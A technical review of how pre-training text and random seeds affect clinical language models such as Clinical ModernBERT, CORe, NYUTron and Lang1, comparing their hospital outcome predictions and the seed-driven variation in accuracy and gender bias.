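Lee and colleagues built Clinical ModernBERT by continuing ModernBERT's pre-training on 13 billion tokens of PubMed abstracts, MIMIC-IV notes and descriptions of medical codes. In one of their tests, models predict a clinical outcome, namely whether an emergency department will admit a patient or send them home. A program generates the input text from the first hour's structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The AUROCs were 95.0 for BERT, 96.8 for each of BioBERT, BioBERT with MIMIC-III notes and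 plain ModernBERT, and 97.7 for Clinical ModernBERT.

A newer general model matched BioBERT without specialised medical pre-training, and adding MIMIC-III to BioBERT did not change its score. Clinical ModernBERT's extra 0.9 points may reflect useful medical text, but they may also reflect exposure to the test patients, because its corpus included MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, which hospitals write only for patients they admit.

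Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, used far more text, including 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical articles and 2.8 billion from 20 clinical datasets. They trained first on both kinds together, then on the clinical text alone. Their model has the same architecture and vocabulary as plain ModernBERT, which they used for comparison. Scores are medians over five fine-tuning seeds. The score on research abstracts rose only slightly, from 89.5 to 89.9, but the score for identifying 14 conditions and traits in MIMIC-III notes rose 9.7 points, from 48.4 to 58.1. The larger version of ModernBERT gained only 2.5 points on the MIMIC-III task, so medical text again helped the larger model less.

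Input length mattered even more on the same task. BioBERT, with its 512-piece limit, scored 26.6, 21.8 points below plain ModernBERT. ModernBERT also has a newer design and a larger general corpus, but Sounack and colleagues partly credit long inputs for their own model's success on these notes.

They also trained a variant whose final stage used biomedical articles instead of clinical text. It did consistently worse on their tasks, even though that stage used 50.7 billion tokens and the clinical one only about 8.4 billion. This agrees with Lewis and colleagues' finding that training on hospital text helps with hospital notes. It is less clear that diverse sources help, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV supplied over 95% of the clinical tokens, so much of the training text came from the same database as the test notes.

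### Recent tests of objective and text

The training objective still has a separate effect in these newer models. When Lee and colleagues directed the masking towards medical terms, their model predicted 63.3% of hidden words correctly, compared with 48.8% under random masking. These figures measure performance on the pre-training task and don't establish a gain on clinical tasks. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) tests a bigger change, temporarily switching from masked-word to next-word prediction, and reports an improvement.

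Training three models on one corpus can separate the effects of vocabulary and starting weights, as *The Word and the Way* (2026) does with German medical text. The first model continues from a general model, the second starts from random weights but keeps the general vocabulary, and the third starts from random weights with a medical vocabulary. The first two differ only in starting weights, and the last two only in vocabulary. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Lewis and colleagues trained a model of the second kind, so their vocabulary results are ambiguous.

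*ClinText-SP and RigoBERTa Clinical* (2025) tests the effect of the corpus by training the same starting model further on different Spanish texts. Published case reports and texts from research competitions each improved results on two datasets, and combining them worked best overall. The competition texts helped slightly more than the case reports, which the paper attributes to their including material related to one of the tests.

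The largest recent set of corpus comparisons is in French. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT models from scratch on different medical corpora, for 20 billion tokens each, and chose the fine-tuning settings using validation data. They scored the models on seven text-mining and classification tasks, rescaled so that 0 is the worst result on a task and 100 the best. Translated PubMed text scored 38, an existing collection of French medical text 46 and unfiltered medical web pages 45. Keeping only web pages with a high density of medical terms raised the score to 78, and also requiring high educational quality raised it to 81.

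The proportion of medical terms in the text predicted the result better than whether the text came from research literature or the web. The wording also mattered, since scores ranged from 2 to 98 depending on which language model rewrote the same 100,000 documents to be denser in medical terms. Scores are rescaled so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100, which exaggerates small differences, and the standard errors are often above 10 points.

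## Experiments that change the pre-training text for hospital outcome prediction

A few research groups have changed the pre-training text and then tested the resulting models on predicting hospital outcomes instead of on text mining. These experiments come closest to measuring how that text affects accuracy, though most also changed other parts of the training setup.

### Articles and patient notes in CORe

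The experiment that changes the least besides the pre-training text is in the paper that introduced CORe. Van Aken and colleagues trained three versions of the model, one on medical articles, one on patient notes and one on both. All three started from BioBERT, kept its vocabulary and learned the same task of matching admission text to outcome text. The table shows AUROC in per cent on the MIMIC-III admission notes, with the ICD+ result in brackets.

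| Text added to BioBERT | Documents | Diagnoses | Procedures | Death in hospital | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.81 (83.17) | 86.36 (87.45) | 82.55 | 71.59 |
| Articles | 13,434 | 82.89 (83.46) | 86.75 (87.43) | 83.64 | 71.99 |
| Patient notes | 42,498 | 83.40 (83.41) | 86.60 (88.37) | 83.60 | 71.96 |
| Both | 55,932 | 83.39 (83.54) | 87.15 (87.65) | 84.04 | 72.53 |

Pre-training on articles and pre-training on patient notes each raised the mortality score by about 1.1 points. The articles version was trained without the patient notes, most of which are records of the fine-tuning patients, so neither hospital text nor repeated exposure to those records is necessary for the improvement. The matching task is a more likely cause of CORe's gain, because both versions learned it. Chance is another possibility, since these are single scores and 1.1 points is barely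 larger than the difference that the choice of test patients could produce.

On diagnoses without ICD+, patient notes added 0.59 points to BioBERT's score and articles only 0.08. This half-point difference is the clearest sign of a corpus effect in the table, but it disappears with ICD+. On procedures, patient notes lead by 0.9 points with ICD+, but articles lead slightly without it. Van Aken and colleagues attribute the patient notes' lead to the more detailed record of procedures in clinical notes. If the notes taught the model more about procedures, though, they should have helped under both sets of labels.

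The patient collection has 3.2 times as many documents, so the comparison changes both the amount and the kind of text. If more documents help, the patient notes had an advantage, and the articles may be more useful per document. But the number of documents is a poor measure of the amount of training. The program draws short random snippets, so one long case report can supply many different pairs, and van Aken and colleagues don't report document lengths or training steps. Training a version on 13,434 randomly chosen patient notes would show how much of the half-point lead depends on the number of documents.

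Van Aken and colleagues also applied the fine-tuned models to 1,118 hospital notes from i2b2 and scored them on five common conditions. The patient-notes version scored 82.3, the articles version 81.5, the combined version 81.2 and BioBERT 80.4. Pre-training on notes from earlier i2b2 challenges does not seem to explain the patient-notes version's lead, because the combined version was trained on the same 4,777 notes and scored lower than the articles version. The differences among the three CORe versions are probably noise.

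The published tests of age and gender used only the combined version of CORe. Running them on the two single-source versions, which have the same vocabulary, starting weights and objective, would show whether hospital text made CORe respond to age.

### Early results on readmission

In 2019, Huang and colleagues tested how pre-training on hospital text affected predictions of whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. They continued BERT Base's pre-training on MIMIC-III notes for about 7 million sequences. They divided the admissions into five parts and, in each of five runs, kept the test part out of pre-training, a precaution that few later studies of MIMIC models took.

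ClinicalBERT scored 71.4 on discharge summaries and BERT scored 69.2, with a standard deviation of nearly two points across runs. An older type of network that processes words in sequence scored 69.4, so BERT's general pre-training gave it no advantage over that network. When the models had only notes from the first two or three days of the stay, ClinicalBERT's lead over BERT fell to between 1.1 and 1.5 points, and the standard deviations rose to three or four points.

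ClinicalBERT, which was pre-trained on hospital text, scored higher than BERT in each comparison, but the margins were too small to be sure of a real difference. Both models were tested on the same five splits, so the difference between their scores may vary less from split to split than either score does, but Huang and colleagues don't report it for each split. BERT also received no extra training to match ClinicalBERT's, so part of any gain may come from longer training.

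### NYUTron

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used far more hospital text in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. They collected 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients from the four hospitals of NYU Langone, a health system in New York. The notes date from 2011 to 2020 and contain 4.1 billion words, including names and other identifying details. Jiang and colleagues used them to pre-train NYUTron, which has BERT Base's architecture, on masked-word prediction alone. Training took three weeks on 24 graphics processors and went through the notes 96 times, for a total of about 390 billion words, three times as many as in BERT's own pre-training.

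After fine-tuning on five tasks, NYUTron scored 94.9 on death in hospital, 89.4 on an index of chronic illness, 87.2 on whether an insurer would refuse the claim, 79.9 on readmission and 78.7 on length of stay. For mortality, the model received real admission notes, which avoids much of the risk that text from a discharge summary reveals the death. The mortality score is not comparable with those on MIMIC-III, because NYU's patients come from all departments and only about 2% of them died.

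Jiang and colleagues compared pre-training texts on only one outcome, readmission. The scores below are medians over five fine-tuning runs on all 392,336 labelled notes, with the standard deviation where they report it.

| Model | Pre-training text | Vocabulary | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUTron | NYU notes | NYU notes | 79.87 ± 0.17 |
| GatorTron (larger) | General text, PubMed, MIMIC-III and University of Florida notes | Its own | 80.14 ± 0.26 |
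| BioBERT 1.2 | General text and PubMed | General English | 76.6 to 77.5 |
| BERT Base | General text | General English | 76.6 to 77.5 |
| Untrained BERT | None | General English | Similar to BERT and BioBERT |

The 53,916 test notes date from June to December 2021, after the pre-training corpus ends. About 6,000 of these patients returned within 30 days, so the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.35 points. The two models pre-trained on clinical text did clearly better than the others, by two to four points. BioBERT, which was pre-trained on research articles, did about as well as a model with no pre-training.

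NYUTron and BioBERT differ in more than their pre-training text. Jiang and colleagues built NYUTron's vocabulary of 50,000 entries from the NYU notes, so more of a long note probably fits into the 512 pieces the model accepts. The extra text could matter, because when they shortened long notes to 100, 200, 300 or 400 words, accuracy rose with each increase in length. (The vocabulary size is slightly uncertain. They report 109 million weights for NYUTron, which is consistent with a vocabulary of 30,000 entries like BERT's, whereas 50,000 entries would bring the total to about 124 million.) They also chose the fine-tuning settings using NYUTron and applied them to every model.

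The amount of pre-training is a less convincing explanation. BERT and BioBERT were both pre-trained for a long time, but neither did much better than an untrained network, so more training on the same kinds of text would probably not have closed the gap.

Jiang and colleagues judge good labelled data to be more valuable than pre-training. They advise hospitals without much computing power to fine-tune someone else's model, preferably one pre-trained on plenty of clinical text.

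### Clinical text and text from the same hospital

NYUTron's lead over BioBERT could come from pre-training on clinical language in general or on the way NYU's doctors write. Comparing NYUTron with GatorTron helps to separate the two, because GatorTron's clinical text came from Florida and Boston. With all the labels, GatorTron scored 0.3 points higher than NYUTron, well within sampling error. With 1,000 labelled notes, NYUTron scored higher, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a benefit of pre-training on text from the same hospital. That evidence is weak, because at 1,000 notes the models' scores varied between runs by as much as nine points. GatorTron is also larger, which may have offset a real benefit to NYUTron from pre-training on NYU's text.

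In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared pre-training text from different sites within NYU Langone. They pre-trained one model on 2.4 billion words from a Manhattan hospital and another on 1.1 billion words from a Brooklyn hospital, and used NYUTron as the model pre-trained on text from all sites. They fine-tuned each model on readmission notes from one of the two hospitals and tested it on both. Fine-tuning on notes from the test hospital always gave better results than fine-tuning on notes from the other. Pre-training on text from all sites gave the best results at both hospitals, but that corpus was also the largest, so its advantage may come from quantity, variety or both.

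In the third test, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned NYUTron on MIMIC-III discharge notes from Boston. They compared it with Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT, which has the same architecture and had already been trained on MIMIC-III notes of all types, presumably including the test notes.

| Labelled MIMIC-III notes | NYUTron | ClinicalBERT (Alsentzer) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Similar | Similar | About 0 |
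| 1,000 | 57.22 | 53.64 | 3.58 |
| 10,000 | 65.56 | 59.14 | 6.42 |
| 42,180 | 67.04 | 63.24 | 3.80 |

NYUTron, which was pre-trained on another city's notes, outperformed Alsentzer and colleagues' model even though the latter had been exposed to text from the test hospital. This is probably because NYUTron had more clinical training. Alsentzer and colleagues used 4.8 million sequences of hospital text, or at most 2.5 billion word pieces. NYUTron processed more than 150 times as many words.

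This result is another reason to think that models such as DischargeBERT gained little on diagnoses because they trained so briefly on hospital text.

### Lang1

The New York group has since built larger models that predict the next word instead of hidden ones. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lang1, a family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Their corpus of clinical notes covers 2003 to 2023 and has nearly 60 billion words, 14.5 times as many as NYUTron's. The main versions drew equally on these notes and on web text. The group tested the models on the same five tasks as NYUTron, using notes from 2024.

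Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in a revised version of the same paper, report an average AUROC of 85.2 for the 1-billion-weight Lang1 and 72.4 for Llama-3.2-1B, a general model of about the same size, after fine-tuning both. The 12.8-point gap seems to overstate the difference. The 2025 version gives scores for each task, both for separate models and for one model fine-tuned on all five tasks together:

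| Task | Lang1-1B, separate models | Llama-3.2-1B, separate models | Llama-3.2-1B, one joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 77 | 72 | 67 |
| Death in hospital | 96 | 95 | 79 |
| Length of stay | 77 | 73 | 64 |
| Chronic illness index | 90 | 88 | 75 |
| Insurance denial | 87 | 85 | 76 |
| Average | 85.4 | 82.6 | 72.2 |

The 2026 average for Llama almost exactly matches that of the joint model, while the average for Lang1 matches that of the separate models. When both use separate models, Lang1 leads by about three points, roughly NYUTron's margin over BERT and BioBERT. The lead is largest on readmission (five points) and smallest on death in hospital (one point). Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggest that medical literature on the web already describes the signs of approaching death, so a general model has less to learn from hospital notes.

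Llama also has a different vocabulary, and it was trained on 9 trillion tokens, almost 30 times as many as Lang1-1B. The amount of training text therefore can't explain Lang1's lead, and the content of that text is a good candidate.

The jointly fine-tuned models allow a comparison with fewer differences between models. Bio-Medical-Llama is Llama-3.2-1B with continued pre-training on biomedical text. Joint fine-tuning lowered the original Llama's scores by an average of 10.4 points, Bio-Medical-Llama's by 3.4 and Lang1-1B's by 0.4. Pre-training on medical text, even from publications, apparently made it easier for a model to learn several hospital tasks at once. A study that fine-tunes a separate model for each task, as the Berlin group did, would not show this benefit.

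### Changing only the hospital corpus

Jiang, Chen and colleagues also trained Lang1 models on three different corpora: NYUTron's notes, the larger collection of notes, and the larger collection plus web text. Models of the same size had the same architecture and vocabulary. The larger collection improved readmission predictions for the 1-billion-weight model but not for the 100-million-weight model, which is about the size of BERT Base. The results for length of stay and insurance denial were similar.

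The larger collection contains more recent and more varied notes, including pathology reports, so the bigger model may not have benefited from quantity alone. Four billion words of hospital text seem to have been enough for a model of BERT's size. This suggests that the volume of notes would not be the main limit on a BERT model pre-trained on a large hospital's records, though MIMIC-III is much smaller than even the NYUTron corpus.

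No version of Lang1 was trained only on web text, so the experiment compares hospital corpora with one another and can't measure the effect of including hospital text. The closest comparison is with a Lang1-1B that started from random weights, which measures the effect of all the pre-training, including the web text. After fine-tuning on all 362,259 labelled readmission notes, this model scored 7.0 points below the pre-trained one in the 2025 version of the paper and 4.7 points below in the 2026 version.

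Pre-training alone did not teach the models to predict outcomes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested Lang1 at intervals during pre-training, without fine-tuning. Its reading comprehension scores rose steadily, but its scores on the hospital tasks stayed near or below chance. Pre-training helped with these tasks only after fine-tuning on labelled notes.

Lang1 also did well on Boston patients, so, as with NYUTron, clinical text from one hospital helped at another. When both models were fine-tuned on MIMIC-III readmission notes, Lang1-1B scored 67.7 and Llama-3.2-1B scored 58.3, with 95% intervals of about ±1.5 points. When they were fine-tuned on NYU notes instead and tested on the same Boston patients, they scored 66.4 and 60.8, respectively.

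Continuing to pre-train an existing general model takes less compute than training from scratch, but Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that the model stops improving sooner and that the benefit of starting from a general model depends on the task. CORe, DischargeBERT and both ClinicalBERTs used continued pre-training.

### Other work with larger models

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reached a similar conclusion on tasks that require finding information in clinical text. Models with 345 million weights and clinical pre-training did substantially better than much larger models that received only a few examples in the prompt, even when the small models had limited labelled data. These tasks don't involve predicting the future, so the findings support the New York results only indirectly.

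*Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) tests continued pre-training on coded hospital records written out as text. Removing that stage lowered AUROC on all four MIMIC-IV tasks. Replacing ordinary-language descriptions with a single token per medical code lowered the AUROC for death in intensive care from 88.7 to 77.2, with the same underlying model and the same two training stages. A model can use what it learned in pre-training only if the input contains words it has seen before.

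Fine-tuning can produce large gains without any new pre-training text. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) fine-tuned a general model of 120 billion weights on 6,400 questions about what would happen to MIMIC-III patients later in their stay. They trained only a small set of added weights, and AUROC rose from 69.9 to 79.9. The baseline was the same model, prompted without fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the pre-training text stops mattering once models are fine-tuned.

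### What each comparison held fixed

| Comparison | Vocabulary | Starting weights | Model size | Amount of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORe, articles or patient notes | Same | Same | Same | Not reported |
| ClinicalBERT (Huang) and BERT | Same | Same | Same | More for ClinicalBERT |
| NYUTron and BioBERT | Different | Different | About the same | Different |
| NYUTron and GatorTron | Different | Different | GatorTron larger | Different |
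| Lang1 on different corpora | Same | Random for all | Same | Not reported |
| Lang1-1B and Llama-3.2-1B | Different | Different | About the same | Far more for Llama |
| Bio-Medical-Llama and Llama | Same | Same | Same | More for Bio-Medical-Llama |

The effects on accuracy tend to be smallest in comparisons that change the least besides the pre-training text. In CORe without ICD+, accuracy differs by at most half a point between pre-training on articles and pre-training on patient notes. A much larger hospital corpus did not improve the smallest Lang1 model. The gaps of three points or more come from comparisons that also change the vocabulary and starting weights.

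That pattern may not mean that the text hardly matters, because the experiments also differ in how much they change the text. The CORe and Lang1 experiments compare one medical corpus with another. NYUTron's comparison with BioBERT is between hospital notes and text that contains none, which is a bigger change and could well have a bigger effect. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to find out, which is to pre-train two BERT models from scratch, one on PubMed and one on hospital notes, with a shared vocabulary and equal training, and then fine-tune both on outcomes.

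None of these experiments tested whether a different corpus changes how a model responds to a patient's age, gender or ethnicity. Jiang, Liu and colleagues broke down NYUTron's accuracy by group and found that it was best for patients aged 10 to 40 and worst for those in their eighties, with milder differences by race. They did this only for NYUTron, so the breakdown doesn't show whether another corpus would have produced a different pattern.

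### How the effect changes with more labelled notes

Pre-training can reduce the amount of labelled data a model needs. On NYU readmission, NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled notes to reach an AUROC of 75%, while the BERT without pre-training needed about 100,000.

If this exchange rate held everywhere, the gap between the models would be easy to work out. Let A(*n*) be the untrained model's AUROC with *n* labelled notes, and let pre-training be worth a factor of *k*. The gap is then

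Gap(*n*) = A(*k* · *n*) − A(*n*).

The gap equals the improvement the untrained model would get from *k* times as many labels. It is small when both models have so few labels that they perform near chance, grows where extra labels help most, and shrinks again as performance levels off. NYUTron's lead over Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT on MIMIC-III followed this pattern, rising from about zero at 100 notes to 6.4 points at 10,000, then falling to 3.8 at 42,180.

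Lang1-1B's lead over Bio-Medical-Llama was largest, at 17.9 points, with 100 labelled notes. It narrowed with more notes but remained even with 362,259. The amount of labelled data at which the gap peaks therefore differs between models, so a study that uses only one amount can measure the gap at its widest or its narrowest.

The formula also implies that the gap should close once labels are plentiful. NYUTron's small lead over GatorTron did close, which suggests that pre-training on text from the same hospital mostly reduces the number of labels needed. NYUTron's lead over BERT and BioBERT was still two to three points at 392,336 labelled notes. Either more labels would close it, or clinical pre-training teaches the model something that fine-tuning does not.

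The MIMIC-III admission-note dataset is small enough that the choice of pre-training corpus could still matter. It has about 34,000 training notes, roughly 3,600 of them for patients who died. For diagnoses, the number of cases of each disease matters more than the total number of notes, and many codes have only a handful of cases. Any corpus effect on diagnoses may therefore be concentrated in the rare codes. Scoring CORe's articles and patient-notes versions separately on rare and common codes would test this without any new pre-training.

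## How much models differ when only the random seed changes

The effect of the pre-training corpus is an average over random seeds, but many of the comparisons so far used one run per model. Chance affects accuracy: a second round of fine-tuning reversed the ranking of CORe and PubMedBERT on mortality prediction. It may matter more for behaviour, because the 2022 study of age, gender and ethnicity apparently tested a single run of each model. Several research groups have measured how much chance matters by training the same model many times and changing only the seed.

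### Why equal scores allow different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Because the test scores are so close, arbitrary details of training, including the seed, determine which of these models the researchers get. The models may still differ sharply on inputs unlike the training data.

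A small example shows how this could happen with admission notes. Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of death as

w₁ · a + w₂ · d,

where a is the age stated in the note and d is the age suggested by the drug list. If the two always agree in real notes, only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give exactly the same AUROC as weights of 0.3 and 0.7. But if researchers change only the stated age, the prediction moves more than twice as far in the first model.

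Ordinary training does not favour either solution. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, and because a and d are equal, both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. BERT is far more complicated, but the same logic explains how its starting weights can affect the trained model in ways that the test score doesn't show. Most of those starting weights come from pre-training, and the fine-tuning seed determines the rest.

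### Pre-training seeds and fine-tuning seeds

The pre-training seed fixes the model's initial weights, the order of the text and the choice of hidden words. The fine-tuning seed fixes the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the labelled notes. Anyone who downloads a checkpoint can vary only the fine-tuning seed, because the developer has already done the pre-training.

Let R be a model's average response to an edit, such as the change in log-odds when "man" becomes "woman". If researchers repeated the whole procedure on the same corpus, the variance of R would be roughly

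Var(R) = σ²(pre-training) + σ²(fine-tuning) + σ²(notes) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of test notes. Van Aken and colleagues used 9,829 notes, which makes the last term small. More notes would not reduce the other two terms, and one run per model gives no estimate of either.

Repeated fine-tuning can show that two checkpoints differ, but attributing the difference to their corpora requires repeating the pre-training as well. This is less of a problem when comparing BioBERT with CORe, because CORe started from BioBERT's weights and so shares the random variation from BioBERT's pre-training. PubMedBERT came from a separate pre-training run and does not share that variation.

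### One BERT fine-tuned 100 times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same BERT Base checkpoint 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out pairs, and on average two models gave the same answer for 93.1% of the pairs.

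McCoy's group then used HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. A model that uses it will conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table shows accuracy on pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Sentence type | Lowest of 100 runs | Mean | Highest |
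|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Nearly all the models failed on passives regardless of seed, so the mistake evidently came from the checkpoint and training data they shared. On the other four types, a researcher with a single run could have concluded, depending on the seed, either that BERT ignores word order or that it handles word order moderately well.

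The models may even have learned different methods. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models fall into two groups, one that uses grammar and one that treats sentences much like bags of words. The groups occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible weights, so the seed seems to affect which region a model ends up in as well as its position there.

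### The MultiBERTs

All of McCoy's models shared one pre-training run. To study the effect of repeating pre-training, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained 25 BERT Base models with different seeds in *The MultiBERTs*, each for two million steps on Wikipedia and BooksCorpus. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task.

On ordinary MNLI pairs, models from the same pre-training run agreed on 93.6% of answers, and models from different runs agreed on 90.1%. On HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, agreement was 88.3% within a run and 81.9% between runs. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pre-training seeds.

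Sellam and colleagues also measured gender bias in how models work out whom a pronoun refers to. For each of the 60 occupations in their test sentences, they calculated how much the pronoun's gender affected the model's answers, then correlated the results with the occupation's gender balance in the United States. A correlation of zero means the model's answers do not follow occupational gender patterns.

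Accuracy was fairly stable across the 25 models, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers trained five classifiers on each model and averaged their scores. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pre-training seeds, compared with an expected 0.05 if the pre-training seed made no difference. When the researchers trained 25 classifiers on each of two models, the average correlations were 0.37 and 0.57, a difference too large to attribute to variation among the classifiers.

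In this test, the BERT weights stayed frozen and only the classifier on top learned the task. Full fine-tuning, which the Berlin group used for admission notes, could reduce the differences caused by pre-training or add new ones.

### A corpus effect averaged over seeds

The same study comes close to directly measuring how the pre-training corpus affects behaviour. Sellam's group randomly swapped male and female pronouns in the pre-training text to weaken the link between gender and occupation. They continued pre-training each of the 25 original models on the altered text for 50,000 steps, and also trained 25 new models on it from scratch.

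| Pre-training text | Accuracy | Bias correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6% | 0.42 |
| Original, then altered text | 62.3% | 0.26 |
| Altered text from scratch | 62.2% | 0.19 |

Pre-training text can therefore change a model's behaviour while leaving its accuracy almost the same. The difference between the original models and those trained from scratch on altered text is 0.23, about twice the standard deviation between seeds. (The new models also had fewer hidden words per sequence, so the text was not quite the only change.)

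A comparison of single runs could easily have missed this effect. If both sets of models have a standard deviation of 0.11, the difference between one random model from each has a standard deviation of 0.11 × √2, or 0.16. About 7% of such pairs would show the effect in the wrong direction, and others would show it at twice its true size. The intervention was also designed specifically to change the behaviour being measured. PubMed articles and hospital notes differ in many ways, and pre-training on one rather than the other could have a smaller average effect on responses to gender.

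Continued pre-training allows a more precise comparison because each altered model has a matching original. The average drop of 0.16 was statistically significant (p = 0.001), even though the two groups' scores overlapped. CORe and BioBERT are just one such pair.

Sellam and colleagues calculated these p-values by repeatedly resampling both the seeds and the test items. Resampling only one can make a result look too certain. When they compared the two versions trained on altered text, they got p = 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

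### Gender correlations in BERT Large

D'Amour and colleagues varied both the pre-training and fine-tuning seeds in one experiment. They pre-trained BERT Large, which has 340 million weights, five times on the same text and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times. The tasks were scoring how similar two sentences are and working out whom a pronoun refers to. For each task, they measured how closely the model's responses to gender followed the gender balance of real occupations.

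Their F statistic compares the variation between pre-training runs with the variation within them. With 20 fine-tunings per run, the pre-training seed accounts for approximately (F − 1) / (F + 19) of the total variance. The last column shows this share, calculated from the published values.

| Measure | Range over 100 models | F | Share from pre-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, test score | 0.87 to 0.90 | 5.7 | 19% |
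| Sentence similarity, gender correlation | 0.30 to 0.70 | 9.7 | 30% |
| Pronouns, accuracy | 0.960 to 0.965 | 49.0 | 71% |
| Pronouns, gender correlation | 0.26 to 0.51 | 7.9 | 26% |

These shares are rough because there were only five pre-training runs. They suggest that both seeds affect behaviour and that the fine-tuning seed may matter more when all the weights are trained. Test scores barely predicted gender correlations (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so choosing the most accurate run would not reliably have given the least or most stereotyped one.

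D'Amour's group also tested the five pre-trained models, without fine-tuning, on StereoSet, a benchmark of social stereotypes. Their overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points. The scores of the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time were closer together than that, although those models differed in size, architecture and training data.

### Altered hospital records

The same paper has the closest equivalent to an altered-input test on hospital data with repeated seeds. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, an older design that processes events in sequence, to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the structured records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. They used three variants of the network with five seeds each. The models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a version of the area under the precision–recall curve.

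Doctors order blood tests at certain times of day for practical reasons as well as medical ones. The researchers shifted the times in each record to see how much the models relied on these routines. In a second version, they also removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The models' scores fell and differed more from one another.

One network was far more sensitive to the edits than another that differed only in its random seed. The edits pushed some predictions across the alarm threshold in both models, but mostly at different moments or for different patients. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day predicted kidney injury just as well, so the other records evidently contain much of the same information.

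This is good evidence that the random seed can affect how a clinical model responds to edited records. We can't infer from it how large the effect would be for BERT with admission notes, because these networks weren't pre-trained and didn't take text as input.

### PolyPythias and the problem of noisy tests

Newer models that predict the next word also vary, though their accuracy is mostly stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pre-training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was consistent among models of the same size, except for two runs at the largest size, which both had sudden jumps in training error. Individual answers were less consistent, with agreement between seeds settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

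Scores on gender-bias tests varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the variation comes more from small or poorly written tests than from real differences in bias. The BERT studies could have the same problem, since a correlation over 60 occupations can shift when a few answers change.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, across 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT Base on a paraphrase recognition task, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. The paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of test pairs, so most of the apparent difference between seeds came from which test pairs each model happened to get wrong. For BERT Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation reflected real differences in the models' overall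 error rates. The BERT Large results of D'Amour and colleagues may therefore overstate the variation to expect in BioBERT or PubMedBERT, which are the size of BERT Base.

This kind of noise is a weak explanation for McCoy's results, where accuracy on whole categories of sentences ranged from near zero to above 60%. It would also be small in the 2022 hospital test, which averaged over thousands of notes.

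### Clinical predictions and patient groups

No published study appears to have repeated the altered-input test on admission notes with several seeds. Research on other clinical models mostly measures how much individual predictions change. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained the same models repeatedly on the same health records and found that predictions for individual patients could change significantly while overall performance stayed stable.

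Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured this for models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They retrained each model 100 times and calculated how often two runs disagreed about whether a patient's risk was above a given threshold. For example, if 20 of the 100 runs put a patient above the threshold, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs of runs disagree, or 32%. For neural networks, changing only the seed could alter a patient's predicted risk about as much as drawing a new set of training patients. Logistic regression often performed as well overall and was much more stable.

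Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, used a design much like BERT fine-tuning. They took image models pre-trained on everyday photographs, added a randomly initialised output layer and trained all the weights on medical images, 50 times for each combination of dataset and architecture. The share of images whose predicted diagnosis depended on the seed ranged from 1.2% for one blood-cell model to 50% for one breast-ultrasound model. This share was lower where models were more accurate.

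The seed is one of several arbitrary choices in building a model. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) reports on 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, in which modelling choices and differences in measurement or population could affect a patient's estimate far more than the limited sample size did. In the BERT comparisons, such modelling choices include class balancing and the learning rate.

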